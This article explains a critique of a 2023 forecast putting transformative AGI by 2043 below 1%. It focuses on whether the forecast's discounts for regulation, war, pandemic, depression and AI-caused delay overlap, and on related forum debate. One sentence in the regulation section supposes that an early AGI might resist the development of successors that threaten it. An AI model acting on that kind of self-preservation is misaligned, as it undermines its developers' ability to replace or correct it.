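# The double-counting objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of transformative AGI by 2043

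## The estimate and its five discounts for disruption

The double-counting objection is a criticism of a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of work people do. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance of a demanding kind of AGI by 2043. Five concern technology, and five are discounts for events that could delay progress: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemic and economic depression. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the discounts overlap, fit poorly with the technical steps they multiply, and are too large. Only the complaint about overlap is strictly a charge of double counting, which means deducting the same risk more than once.

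### The contest and its definition of AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy opened in March 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on either of two questions and offered $225,000 across six winning entries. One question was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. The judges had already disclosed their own answers, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Even the lowest was about 25 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4%.

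The paper was not among the six winners chosen from 135 submissions to the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). This is weak evidence about its quality, since Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked a different set of winners.

Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, advised semiconductor companies as a consultant, and was a research engineer at OpenAI when the paper came out. He had also placed near the top of several forecasting tournaments. Their training is mostly relevant to the technical half of the estimate. They say they are not experts on war, and they rely on other forecasters for that part.

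The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can train, quickly and affordably, to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI, and they take it to require systems that exist and run at scale by the deadline. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the AI, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They estimate that this is above the 90th percentile of what people earn worldwide, so they consider it lenient.

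The other requirements are also demanding. Cars and trucks that automate every driving job would not meet them, and neither would a conversational AGI as intelligent as any human that needed an outsized amount of computing to run, or robots that could do most manual labor but cost more than low-wage workers. The requirement of scale also matters for the discounts, because a war that wrecks chip factories can keep transformative AGI from arriving by 2043 even if the software already works.

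### Ten probabilities and their product

The table gives the ten factors in the order in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply them, with the running product alongside.

| Factor | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
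| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.06% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The technical steps, in the top five rows, multiply to 1.06%. The five derailment factors multiply to 37.7%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see a 62.3% chance that at least one disruption prevents transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have arrived. Most of the pessimism still comes from the technical steps, because setting every derailment factor to 100% would raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.06%.

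The lowest factor is the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, and they give an 80% chance that an AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expect it to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. The 46% for chips and power is an average over seven scenarios. The chance of success is 98% if AGI needs fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers and below 1% if it needs a billion.

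Multiplying like this is legitimate only under a condition. The quantity wanted is a joint probability, the probability that several events all happen. For two events the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose that an outdoor concert needs the band to arrive and the power to stay on, and that over 100 evenings the band arrives on 80 and the power stays on for 80. Storms cause most of both failures, so on the 80 evenings when the band arrives, the power stays on for 76. The conditional probability is therefore 76 out of 80, or 95%, and the concert goes ahead on 80% × 95% = 76% of evenings. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives only 64%, which is too low because it counts the same storms twice.

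The rule extends to ten events, and it is exact even when the events depend on one another, provided that each probability is conditional on everything before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders label every entry in their table as conditional on prior steps. As an example of how the method fails, they cite Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each. A candidate who has survived five such stages probably has a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

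Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake and list their adjustments. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect chip factories and power plants to be built far faster than today. They also rate the risks of disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics higher than they otherwise would, and the risk of natural pandemics lower. They concede in a footnote that some factors might make more sense in another order, for instance with chip production conditional on the absence of derailments. They kept the table's order to group positive and negative factors separately, and judged that the order makes little difference to the 2043 figure.

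### Delay past the deadline

It is easy to misread the 70% for war as the chance of peace. A derailment, in the sense that matters here, is a disruption that delays transformative AGI past the 2043 deadline, and a derailment factor is the probability that no such delay occurs. Plenty of wars, pandemics and slumps could happen without counting. In general form,

derailment factor = 1 − P(disruption) × P(delay past the deadline, given the disruption).

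The second probability depends on slack, the time between when transformative AGI would have arrived without disruption and the 2043 deadline. A war that delayed AGI by four years would move an arrival in 2033 to 2037, which still meets the deadline, but would derail an arrival in 2041 by pushing it to 2045.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will more likely than not arrive near the end of the period, "say, in the final five years." Their reason is that it is hard to achieve and unlikely to meet the deadline at all. A setback of a few years would then have a decent chance of delaying it past 2043. Such setbacks are not that rare over two decades. An event that happens once a century on average has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and if there are five such events and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%.

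The discounts therefore depend on the technical estimate. Someone who thinks the technical steps will probably be complete by the early 2030s cannot use the 37.7% unchanged, because most delays would not push transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years may want to cut the derailment risks substantially.

Their companion estimate of 41% for 2100 shows how much the discounts depend on slack in the timeline. For that date, they raise the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation to 90%, by AI-caused delay to 95%, by war to 90%, by pandemics to 95% and by depression to 98%, for a product of about 72%. More wars and pandemics should occur in 77 years than in 20, but the discount is smaller because there is time to recover from them.

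### War

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AGI past the 2043 deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war derails transformative AGI, so the factor for war is 70%.

Most of the 40% concerns Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If that risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding such a conflict for 15 years is 0.86³, or 64%, which leaves a 36% risk. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 40%. A looser extrapolation from a poll of international relations scholars gave 71%. Metaculus forecasts for war between great powers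 more broadly ranged from about 20% to 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lean toward the low end, citing the relative peace of their own lifetimes, and suggest perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for global war. They then adjust the combined risk "substantially" upward, to 40%, because of AGI itself. A country that sees a rival close to AGI may conclude that it is about to lose its exports, military strength and standing, and that it has little time to act. AI could also upset the military balance directly. The adjustment is smaller than "substantially" suggests. The two risks would combine to 37% if they were independent, and to 30% if one fell entirely inside the other, so moving to 40% adds between three and ten percentage points.

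The 75% is based on the threat to chip supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making all of the advanced AI chips that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at, and its chairman had warned that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, since they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Even a bloodless takeover followed by trade sanctions could cut off supply. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but they would have little free capacity, and adapting a chip design to another company's process takes years. The remaining 25% covers limited fighting and wars that start when transformative AGI is almost finished.

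### Pandemics and depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat natural and engineered pandemics as separate risks. They give each a 95% chance of not delaying transformative AGI past 2043, so the chance that neither does is about 90% (95% × 95%).

For natural pandemics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a published estimate of about a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which implies an 18% risk over 20 years. They don't explain how they get from 18% to 5%, but the reduction implies that a little over a quarter of such pandemics would delay transformative AGI past 2043. They are optimistic about the rest because vaccines may come quickly, AI may help design countermeasures, and the delay may be short.

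Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show more of their working for the engineered pandemic figure, though it is rough. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes implies about a 2.3% risk by 2042 of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a billion people. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives a 3% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic within a century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders scale this to 0.6% over 20 years, then multiply by ten, assuming that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone. From these and a similar forecast they take a range of 2% to 6%. They halve it to allow for pandemics that come too late or do too little, double it to allow for AI that makes pathogens easier to design, and settle on 5%. They don't count a pandemic released by transformative AGI, because the event they are forecasting would already have happened.

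Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% chance that a depression derails transformative AGI, which gives a factor of 95%. They treat the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology, which suggests a risk of 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years. They then assume that half of such depressions would not delay transformative AGI past 2043. They admit that the historical evidence is mixed. Applications for US utility patents fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, but people still invented a great deal in the 1930s.

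### Regulation and AI-caused delay

The 70% for regulation and the 90% for AI-caused delay have no comparable support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders introduce both numbers with "We guess" and do not split either into a chance of intervention and a chance that it lasts long enough to matter.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do give reasons to take the risks seriously. Societies have held back biological weapons since the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. As machines that talk and think became cheaper, people would fear for their jobs and governments for their security. The contest's judges put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI between 5% and 50%, and if the public came to agree with them, it might well demand a halt. An early AGI that was superintelligent but expensive might also cause delay, either by warning its makers to slow down or by resisting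 the development of successors that threatened it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the economic benefits will most likely keep the technology advancing despite these risks. These considerations make some discount reasonable, but they would support 85% for regulation about as well as 70%.

The two guesses multiply to 63%, while the estimates for war, pandemics and depression, which are supported by tables of forecasts, multiply to 60%. Nearly half of the total discount for disruption therefore comes from guesses with no calculation behind them.

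## Do the disruptions overlap with one another?

The phrase "double counting" comes from a forum user, zchuang, who wrote that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seemed at first glance to be "double counting a lot of the categories of derailment". The worry was that one disaster can lead to another. If a pandemic causes a depression and the depression helps start a war, a forecaster who deducts separately for each may deduct three times for a single chain of events. zchuang also asked whether a war might speed up AGI by intensifying a race, but that is a separate objection about whether war should lower the estimate or raise it.

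In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders wrote that the odds of pandemics, wars and regulation felt "decently independent", but acknowledged that this view might underweight pandemics causing depressions that cause wars, or wars in which someone releases an engineered pathogen. The worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past hundred years or so looked "fairly independent" to Sanders. In any case, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had tried to estimate each probability "conditional on the others not occurring".

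zchuang then proposed putting all delay into one bin, and gave the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War as events that depended on one another. Another forum user, Prometheus, wanted something similar: a single probability that recession, war, regulation or anything else slows or halts progress. Prometheus's reason was that a forecaster can always think of more things to go wrong, such as a collapse of American democracy or AIs hacking the power grid, and can push the product toward zero by listing them. Ten extra discounts of 5% each, for example, would cut any estimate by 40%.

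Sanders saw a practical problem with the bin, because a forecaster would still estimate its probability by looking up how often pandemics and world wars happen. The combined figure would therefore still rest on mostly separate considerations. Sanders also thought that neither a model with 1,000 parameters nor a model with one would convince anybody. Ten factors, backed by a few dozen subfactors, seemed to Sanders a manageable compromise.

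Sanders argues that the disasters are roughly independent and that each probability is conditional. Either claim, if true, would justify multiplying the probabilities. If the probabilities are conditional, the multiplication is valid however strongly the disasters are linked.

### What multiplying does to an overlap

Suppose war and economic depression are the only possible disruptions in 1,000 futures where transformative AGI would otherwise arrive by 2043. At the published risks of 30% and 5%, war derails it in 300 futures and depression in 50. If 30 futures are counted in both groups because one disruption caused the other, 320 miss the deadline and 680 meet it, so the chance of avoiding derailment is 68%. Multiplying the stand-alone factors instead gives 70% × 95% = 66.5%.

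The gap is only 1.5 percentage points because multiplication already allows for some overlap. Independent risks of 30% and 5% would coincide by chance in 15 futures out of 1,000, and multiplication counts those 15 only once. It double-counts the other 15 of the 30 futures in which both occur. Adding the two risks, to get 35%, would double-count all 30. If war and depression overlapped this much and nothing else changed, the headline estimate would rise from 0.40% to 0.41%.

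Using a conditional probability removes the error. Of the 700 futures that war doesn't derail, depression derails 20, so the depression factor should be 680 out of 700, or about 97%, instead of 95%. As in the concert example, the product is exact if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, however strongly the events are linked.

Taken literally, Sanders's wording, "conditional on the others not occurring", would overstate the chance of avoiding all the disruptions. In the example, 950 futures escape a derailing depression, and 680 of those (71.6%) also escape a derailing war. Multiplying 71.6% by 97.1% gives 69.5%, but the correct figure is 68%. Sanders was writing a quick forum comment and probably meant the version in the paper's table, which makes each step conditional on prior steps.

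### Conditional probabilities or stand-alone rates

If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each estimate conditional on the earlier rows, as they state in their table, the double-counting objection fails. The best place to check is the last row, depression, which comes after regulation, AI-caused delay, war and pandemic. Its 95% should be the probability of avoiding derailment by depression, given that none of the other four has derailed progress.

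Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their historical rate of 0.5% a year for depressions as conditional on being in a world on track for transformative AGI, but they don't appear to adjust it for the absence of a major war or pandemic. The rate is taken from two whole centuries, so it includes any depression that a war or pandemic helped to cause. It is based on a single event, the Great Depression, which began only 11 years after the end of a world war.

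The omission matters more because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves mention depressions as a consequence of pandemics. If a pandemic delays transformative AGI by causing a depression, that future counts toward the 10% risk for pandemics and should be subtracted from the 5% for depressions. They don't show that they subtracted it.

AI-caused delay raises the same difficulty. Prometheus asked whether an AGI's warning to slow down would not be a case of regulation derailing transformative AGI, since an AI that has not seized power needs humans to act on its advice. A company might instead slow down voluntarily, or an AI might obstruct work on its successors. Those possibilities could conceivably account for 10% on their own, but the 10% is a guess, and nobody can tell how much of it Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant for them.

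There is some evidence on the other side. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that forecasts of a war over Taiwan and forecasts of a wider war between great powers "may overlap substantially", and they merge the two into a single 40% instead of multiplying. This merging is a small version of zchuang's bin. They multiply the factors for natural and engineered pandemics, but overlap matters little there, because two independent 5% risks coincide only 0.25% of the time.

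Sanders was also aware of the general mistake. Commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one of the contest's winning essays, Sanders agreed with another reader that "the greater error is assuming independence of each stage". In reply to a different critic, Sanders restated the whole estimate as two steps: the chance of developing transformative AGI assuming no derailments, and the chance of being derailed while otherwise on track. The second step is a single probability covering all kinds of derailment, which is roughly what zchuang had asked for.

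Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that the numbers were supposed to be conditional probabilities, and they adjusted several of them for being in a world close to AGI. But they show no sign of having adjusted the five derailment factors for one another. The war, pandemic and depression factors are therefore probably close to stand-alone rates. The regulation factor comes first, so there was no earlier derailment to adjust it for.

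### Whether the disasters cluster in practice

If the factors are stand-alone rates, the defense depends on Sanders's claim about independence, which the history of the last century does not support very well. Troopships and crowded army camps helped spread the 1918 influenza. War debts and reparations weakened the financial system that broke down after 1929. The slump that followed helped the Nazi party rise from under 3% of the German vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and Germany started a world war seven years later.

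One disruption does not always make another more likely. COVID-19 caused a sharp recession in the United States, but it lasted only two months and did not become a depression. War production in the 1940s brought the American economy back to full employment, so a major war can make a depression less likely, at least in countries that escape heavy bombing.

Disasters that happen years apart can also overlap in the sense that matters here, because each factor covers about 20 years. A slump in 1929 and a war in 1939 overlap if the same forecast period contains both. A rough count covers the 104 periods of 20 years from 1900–1919 to 2003–2022, with a new one starting every year. A world war began in 34% of them, the 1918 influenza in 18% and the Great Depression in 19%. If those were independent, none of the three would have begun in 44% of the periods. The actual figure is 62%, because most periods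 that had one of these disasters also had another.

Sanders's list of the worst events also includes the 2008 recession and COVID-19. Adding them narrows the gap, but 47% of the periods still escaped every disruption, compared with the 35% that independence would imply.

This is weak evidence because the periods overlap heavily, a handful of events could cluster by chance, and starting the count in a different year would change the numbers. Also, none of the disasters derailed work on transformative AGI, since nobody was close to building it when they happened. But Sanders had only these same few events as evidence, and they somewhat favor zchuang's view.

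The count also suggests an answer to Sanders's question about how anyone would estimate a bin. A forecaster can count the periods that had at least one serious disruption, instead of counting the disruptions and combining their rates. The forecaster must still judge which events are serious enough, and the method doesn't help estimate regulation or AI-caused delay, which have no comparable record.

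### One deadline for every disruption

Derailments would be correlated even if the disasters themselves were independent. Whether a war, a pandemic or a depression would delay transformative AGI past 2043 depends in each case on how long before the deadline AGI would otherwise have arrived.

When another reader asked about the loss of TSMC, Sanders expected it to cause a delay of a few years. If transformative AGI was otherwise likely to come in the last five or ten years of the period, Sanders thought such a delay might have a 50/50 chance of pushing it beyond 2043. Much of that uncertainty is about when AGI would arrive without a disruption, and in any given future that date is the same for every disruption.

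An extreme case shows how large the effect could be. Let half of the on-track futures have so much slack that nothing can derail them, and let every risk in the other half be double the published figure. Regulation and war then each have a 60% chance of derailing transformative AGI in that half, AI-caused delay and pandemics 20%, and depression 10%. The average risk from each source is the same as before. In the half with little slack, the chance of escaping all five is

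40% × 80% × 40% × 80% × 90% = 9%.

In the other half, the chance of avoiding all the disruptions is 100%. The average is 55%, compared with 37.7% from multiplying the published factors, and this raises the headline estimate from 0.40% to 0.58%.

Slack almost certainly varies less than this, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect any success to come late. A milder version halves every published risk in half of the futures and multiplies it by 1.5 in the other half. The chance of avoiding all five disruptions is then 42%, and the headline estimate is 0.44%.

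Properly conditional factors would also account for this. A future that has avoided derailment by regulation and war is somewhat more likely to have plenty of slack, so the pandemic and depression factors that follow should be a little higher than their stand-alone values. This adjustment is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with pandemics or depressions themselves.

### Disasters that are fatal only together

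Treating the disruptions separately may also make the estimate too high. Suppose that transformative AGI would otherwise arrive in 2038, but a war delays it by three years and a depression delays it by another three. Either delay alone would still allow it to arrive by 2043, but together they push the date to 2044. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that each kind of disruption delays transformative AGI past 2043, but they apply no separate discount for combinations.

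Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this omission. A 40% chance of severe war and a 30% chance of derailment by war leave a 10% chance of a severe war that does not derail transformative AGI. The same subtraction leaves 5% for depressions and about 13% for natural pandemics on the scale of 1918. If these disasters are independent, roughly 3% of the futures that avoid all five derailments would contain at least two of them. Even if every such combination derailed transformative AGI, the chance of avoiding derailment would fall only from 37.7% to about 36.5%.

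The true effect could be somewhat larger, since smaller wars and recessions can also add up. If disasters tend to cause one another, as zchuang argued, they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. However, the combined delay may be shorter than the sum of the separate delays, because a pandemic that closes chip factories adds little delay if a war has already closed them.

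### How far overlap can move the estimate

The possible range is easy to work out if the five published risks are taken as stand-alone rates.

| Assumption | Chance of avoiding all five derailments | Estimate for 2043 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No two derailments ever fall in the same future | 15% | 0.16% |
| Derailments are independent | 37.7% | 0.40% |
| Derailments overlap completely | 70% | 0.74% |
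| No derailments at all | 100% | 1.06% |

Complete overlap means that regulation and war occur in the same 30% of futures, and that the three smaller risks fall entirely inside that 30%. Correlation cannot raise the chance of avoiding all five disruptions above 70%, because regulation and war each carry a 30% risk on their own. To raise the estimate from 0.74% to 1.06%, a critic has to argue that the risk estimates themselves are too high.

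As a rule of thumb, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who fill in their own probabilities keep only the least likely factor from a set of highly correlated ones. Treating all five derailments as such a set leaves a single factor of 70% and gives 0.74%, the same result as complete overlap.

Removing most of the listed disruptions as duplicates would go too far. The clearest candidates for removal are depression, which may result from a war or pandemic, and AI-caused delay, which may happen through regulation. Dropping both raises the estimate from 0.40% to 0.47%, and even this overstates the effect of the overlap, since some depressions aren't caused by wars or pandemics.

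Overlap between regulation and war would matter more, because they are the two largest discounts. If they coincided completely and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 0.57%. It is harder to explain why they would coincide. Alarm at the approach of AGI could provoke both, but a government that is fighting a war, or expects to, has much more reason to speed up its own AI development than to restrict it.

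## Do the disruption risks fit the technical steps they multiply?

Even if the five disruptions did not overlap, they could still be inconsistent with the technical steps. Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, argued on the forum that they are. He had only skimmed the paper and put little weight on its conclusion, but he pointed to three places where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seemed to have mishandled conditional probabilities.

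Much of the case that war could derail AGI depends on Taiwan's chip factories, but the estimate also includes a 46% chance that chip production expands massively. Ngo argued that Taiwan would probably matter far less if that happened. Ngo also pointed out that extensive regulation would slow work on algorithms and hardware, so if those steps succeed, there probably wasn't much regulation.

The last criticism was that little time would be left for anything to go wrong after the technical steps were finished. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give those steps about a 1% chance of being finished by 2043, so if the steps are finished by then, it will probably be just before the deadline. Ngo therefore thought the 62% chance of derailment should be far smaller.

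### Two readings of the multiplication

Whether these criticisms work depends on what the 1.06% for the technical steps is a probability of. Each factor is supposed to be conditional on the ones before it, so taken literally, the estimate is

P(technical steps completed by 2043) × P(no derailment, given that they are completed).

This version makes little sense. As Sanders wrote in reply to Ngo, once the first five events have happened, transformative AGI has arrived, and the derailments aren't supposed to reverse it. The second term should then be 100%. The first term would already account for every war or law that might have stopped the work, so multiplying by 37.7% would count those disruptions twice.

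Sanders initially defended the discounts by saying that AGI would come well before transformative AGI, so it was reasonable to discuss derailments in a world that already had AGI. Ngo answered that this breaks the multiplication, because the first five factors end in one event and the next five are conditional on a different one. Sanders then gave the two-step version of the estimate, in which the derailment factors apply to any world otherwise on track, whether or not any of the technical steps has happened yet:

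P(on time if nothing derails it) × P(nothing derails it, given that it would otherwise be on time).

This calculation is valid. Out of 10,000 possible futures, about 106 would reach transformative AGI by 2043 without disruptions. Disruptions stop 66 of those, leaving 40, which gives the 0.4% estimate.

### Regulation and timing

Ngo's point about regulation is correct on the literal reading, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy regulation, and that heavy regulation halves the chance of technical success. Given that the technical steps have succeeded, the chance that there was heavy regulation is

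(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 18%.

The factor for regulation would rise from 70% to 82%, and the headline estimate from 0.40% to 0.47%. Even this increase is too small for regulation that counts as a derailment, because such regulation prevents success by 2043 and so has zero probability given a success.

On the clarified reading, the argument fails. If a government bans advanced AI in 2030 and the technology would otherwise have arrived in 2040, that future still counts among the 106. Being on track is therefore no evidence that the ban won't come. It may even be evidence that a ban is more likely, since fast progress frightens people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the risk of regulation for that reason. After the exchange, Ngo no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70%, but would usually leave regulation out of a forecast to tell people what happens if nobody acts.

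The timing criticism also depends on the literal reading. Suppose AGI is due at the start of 2041, two years before the deadline, and each year has a 1% chance of a disruption that would delay it by more than two years. The risk is about 2% if only disruptions after the start of 2041 count, but about 17% if all those from 2023 to 2041 count, as they do on the clarified reading.

Ngo anticipated this answer but doubted that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had applied it consistently. Some of their risks seem to assume that AGI already exists. For example, AGI can't help design a pathogen that causes a pandemic until someone has built AGI. Sanders replied that AGI would probably exist in most of the on-track scenarios. This only partly answers the objection, since AGI might exist for just the last few of the 20 years.

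The possible error is small, though. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had neither doubled the engineered pandemic risk to allow for AI nor raised the risk of war to allow for AGI, their headline estimate would be between 0.42% and 0.45%, depending on how far the risks of a Taiwan war and a global war overlap. Removing both adjustments goes too far, because weaker AI can help design pathogens and governments can start to fear AGI before it arrives.

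### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Ngo's point about Taiwan holds on either reading. If the world is on track for transformative AGI, chip production is expanding enormously, and it would be surprising if all the new factories were on one island. Ngo thought a 30% chance of derailment by war was reasonable if production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if it was set to scale up massively. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and conceded that the estimate might be "too anchored to today's distribution of production".

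Another forum commenter, Ben West, questioned whether TSMC was as hard to replace as the paper assumed. West had the impression that Samsung's manufacturing technology was only about one generation behind TSMC's, and Intel's about two. West also thought that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had been using Samsung for its best graphics chips a year earlier. Samsung did make the gaming chips Nvidia launched in 2020, but TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main data-center chip of that generation. Nvidia can therefore design chips for Samsung to make, but this doesn't show that Samsung could have supplied the AI industry.

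Sanders replied that replacing TSMC was possible but slow. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs and bid for capacity that Samsung had already promised to other customers. Engineers would have to make new masks (the stencils used to print circuits onto silicon) and fix early manufacturing defects. Samsung would also need new factories, because TSMC's other customers would be looking for a supplier too. Meanwhile, companies might put off investing until they knew whether the war would spread.

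Sanders thought that Nvidia in 2023 would probably lose a bidding war to Apple. Sanders also imagined a 2035 in which Nvidia, worth $10 trillion, already dominates production at both Samsung and TSMC. Nvidia couldn't then move its TSMC orders to Samsung, because it would already be using Samsung's factories. West accepted that a delay of a couple of years would probably matter if AGI was due shortly before 2043.

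The 2035 scenario is a reasonable answer to West but a weaker one to Ngo. If Samsung's factories are already making AI chips, they can't replace TSMC's lost output, but they keep producing their own. The delay depends on the share of world output that disappears. If output doubles every two years, losing half of it sets production back two years, losing 70% about three and a half years, and losing 90% more than six and a half. The real delay could be shorter if the surviving factories switched from phone chips to AI chips, or longer if the war also cut off materials and equipment.

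Advanced chip production has started to spread beyond Taiwan since the paper came out. TSMC began mass-producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The Arizona wafers still had to go to Taiwan then for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, so a war would have interrupted that supply too. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips. Even if that happens, the company would lose most of its output of those chips if it lost Taiwan.

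This supports a smaller discount for war, but not a negligible one. Lowering the chance that a severe war causes a derailment from 75% to 50% raises the headline estimate to 0.46%. On the forum, Sanders suggested about 50% for the loss of TSMC. Lowering the chance to 25% gives 0.51%, and removing war from the calculation gives 0.57%.

Moving factories out of Taiwan could also change the chance of a war. China would have less to gain by seizing the island, but the United States would have less reason to defend it.

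### Christiano's objection that war is not a step

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, objected to including war in the list. As Christiano understood it, 0.7 was a forecast of AGI made after thinking explicitly about war, divided by one made before. (Christiano wrote the ratio upside down.) On this view, war lengthens timelines, and it would make sense to list considerations that shorten them too. Christiano had also complained that a war or a chip shortage only makes AGI harder to build, so a forecaster should add up the setbacks instead of requiring that none of them happens.

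Sanders answered that a war would not make AGI impossible but might delay it past 2043. Christiano had guessed that the earlier factors might mean the probability of developing AGI "given that nothing weird happens in the world". Sanders replied "Bingo" and added that forecasting the parts separately was easier than blending them invisibly.

Christiano's description of the 0.7 is accurate, but it doesn't make the multiplication wrong. In the example of 10,000 futures, the forecast is 106 successes before considering disruptions and 40 after. The ratio, 37.7%, equals the probability that an on-track future escapes derailment, as long as disruptions can only remove successes. If a war could also speed up AGI enough for an otherwise late future to meet the deadline, some successes would come from outside the 106, and the ratio would no longer equal that probability. Christiano was therefore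 right to ask about considerations that shorten timelines.

### Whether the technical forecasts already include disruptions

The clarified reading also requires that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept disruptions out of their technical forecasts, which is hard to do. Christiano noticed that their 60% for algorithms seemed to be an all-things-considered estimate that drew heavily on evidence of how complicated projects go wrong in practice. Some of those projects presumably went wrong because of recessions, regulators or lost funding.

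Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars to support the 40% factor, arguing that AGIs might not learn every task faster than people do. But in the same discussion, Sanders listed regulation among the things that could still delay self-driving taxis. To the extent that regulators caused the slow progress, the estimate deducts the same kind of risk twice, first in the 40% factor and again in the 70% factor for regulation.

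Hardware trends raise a similar problem. Computer chips kept improving through the oil shocks of the 1970s, the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. If those crises slowed the improvement, a forecaster who extends the long-run trend has already allowed for more crises like them. If they didn't, they are poor evidence that similar crises would derail AGI.

This argument has limited force against the discounts for war, pandemic and depression, which mostly concern disasters worse than any since the first commercial microchips in the early 1960s. That period has had no world war, no depression on the scale of the 1930s and no pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza relative to population, so a trend drawn from it can't include much damage from such disasters.

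Regulation is harder to separate because ordinary rules have already shaped the history of almost every technology. Permits and safety reviews, for instance, affect how quickly companies build power plants, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't clearly distinguish such delays from regulation that counts as a derailment. If the technical factors already included all the regulatory risk, the headline estimate should be 0.57%. The true correction is probably much smaller, since halting AI development would be far more drastic than delaying a permit.

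### The multiple-stage fallacy

Ngo called the paper a central example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term for splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a tiny number. This method can go wrong because the outcome could happen without some of the stages, or because people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the early stages have succeeded.

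Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss both errors and write that they are "innocent of both sins". They say they chose steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that their one opinionated assumption is that it will run on silicon chips from expensive factories. They also point to their adjustments for a world on course for transformative AGI. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, thought it premature to call the method a fallacy because Yudkowsky had based the idea on only two examples. Kaufman noted that people routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, with fairly good results.

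The label adds little to the specific criticisms, but the second error suggests a problem with the discounts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the steps a 1.06% chance, so it would be a big surprise if they turned out to be on track. One explanation would be that AGI is much easier to build than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought.

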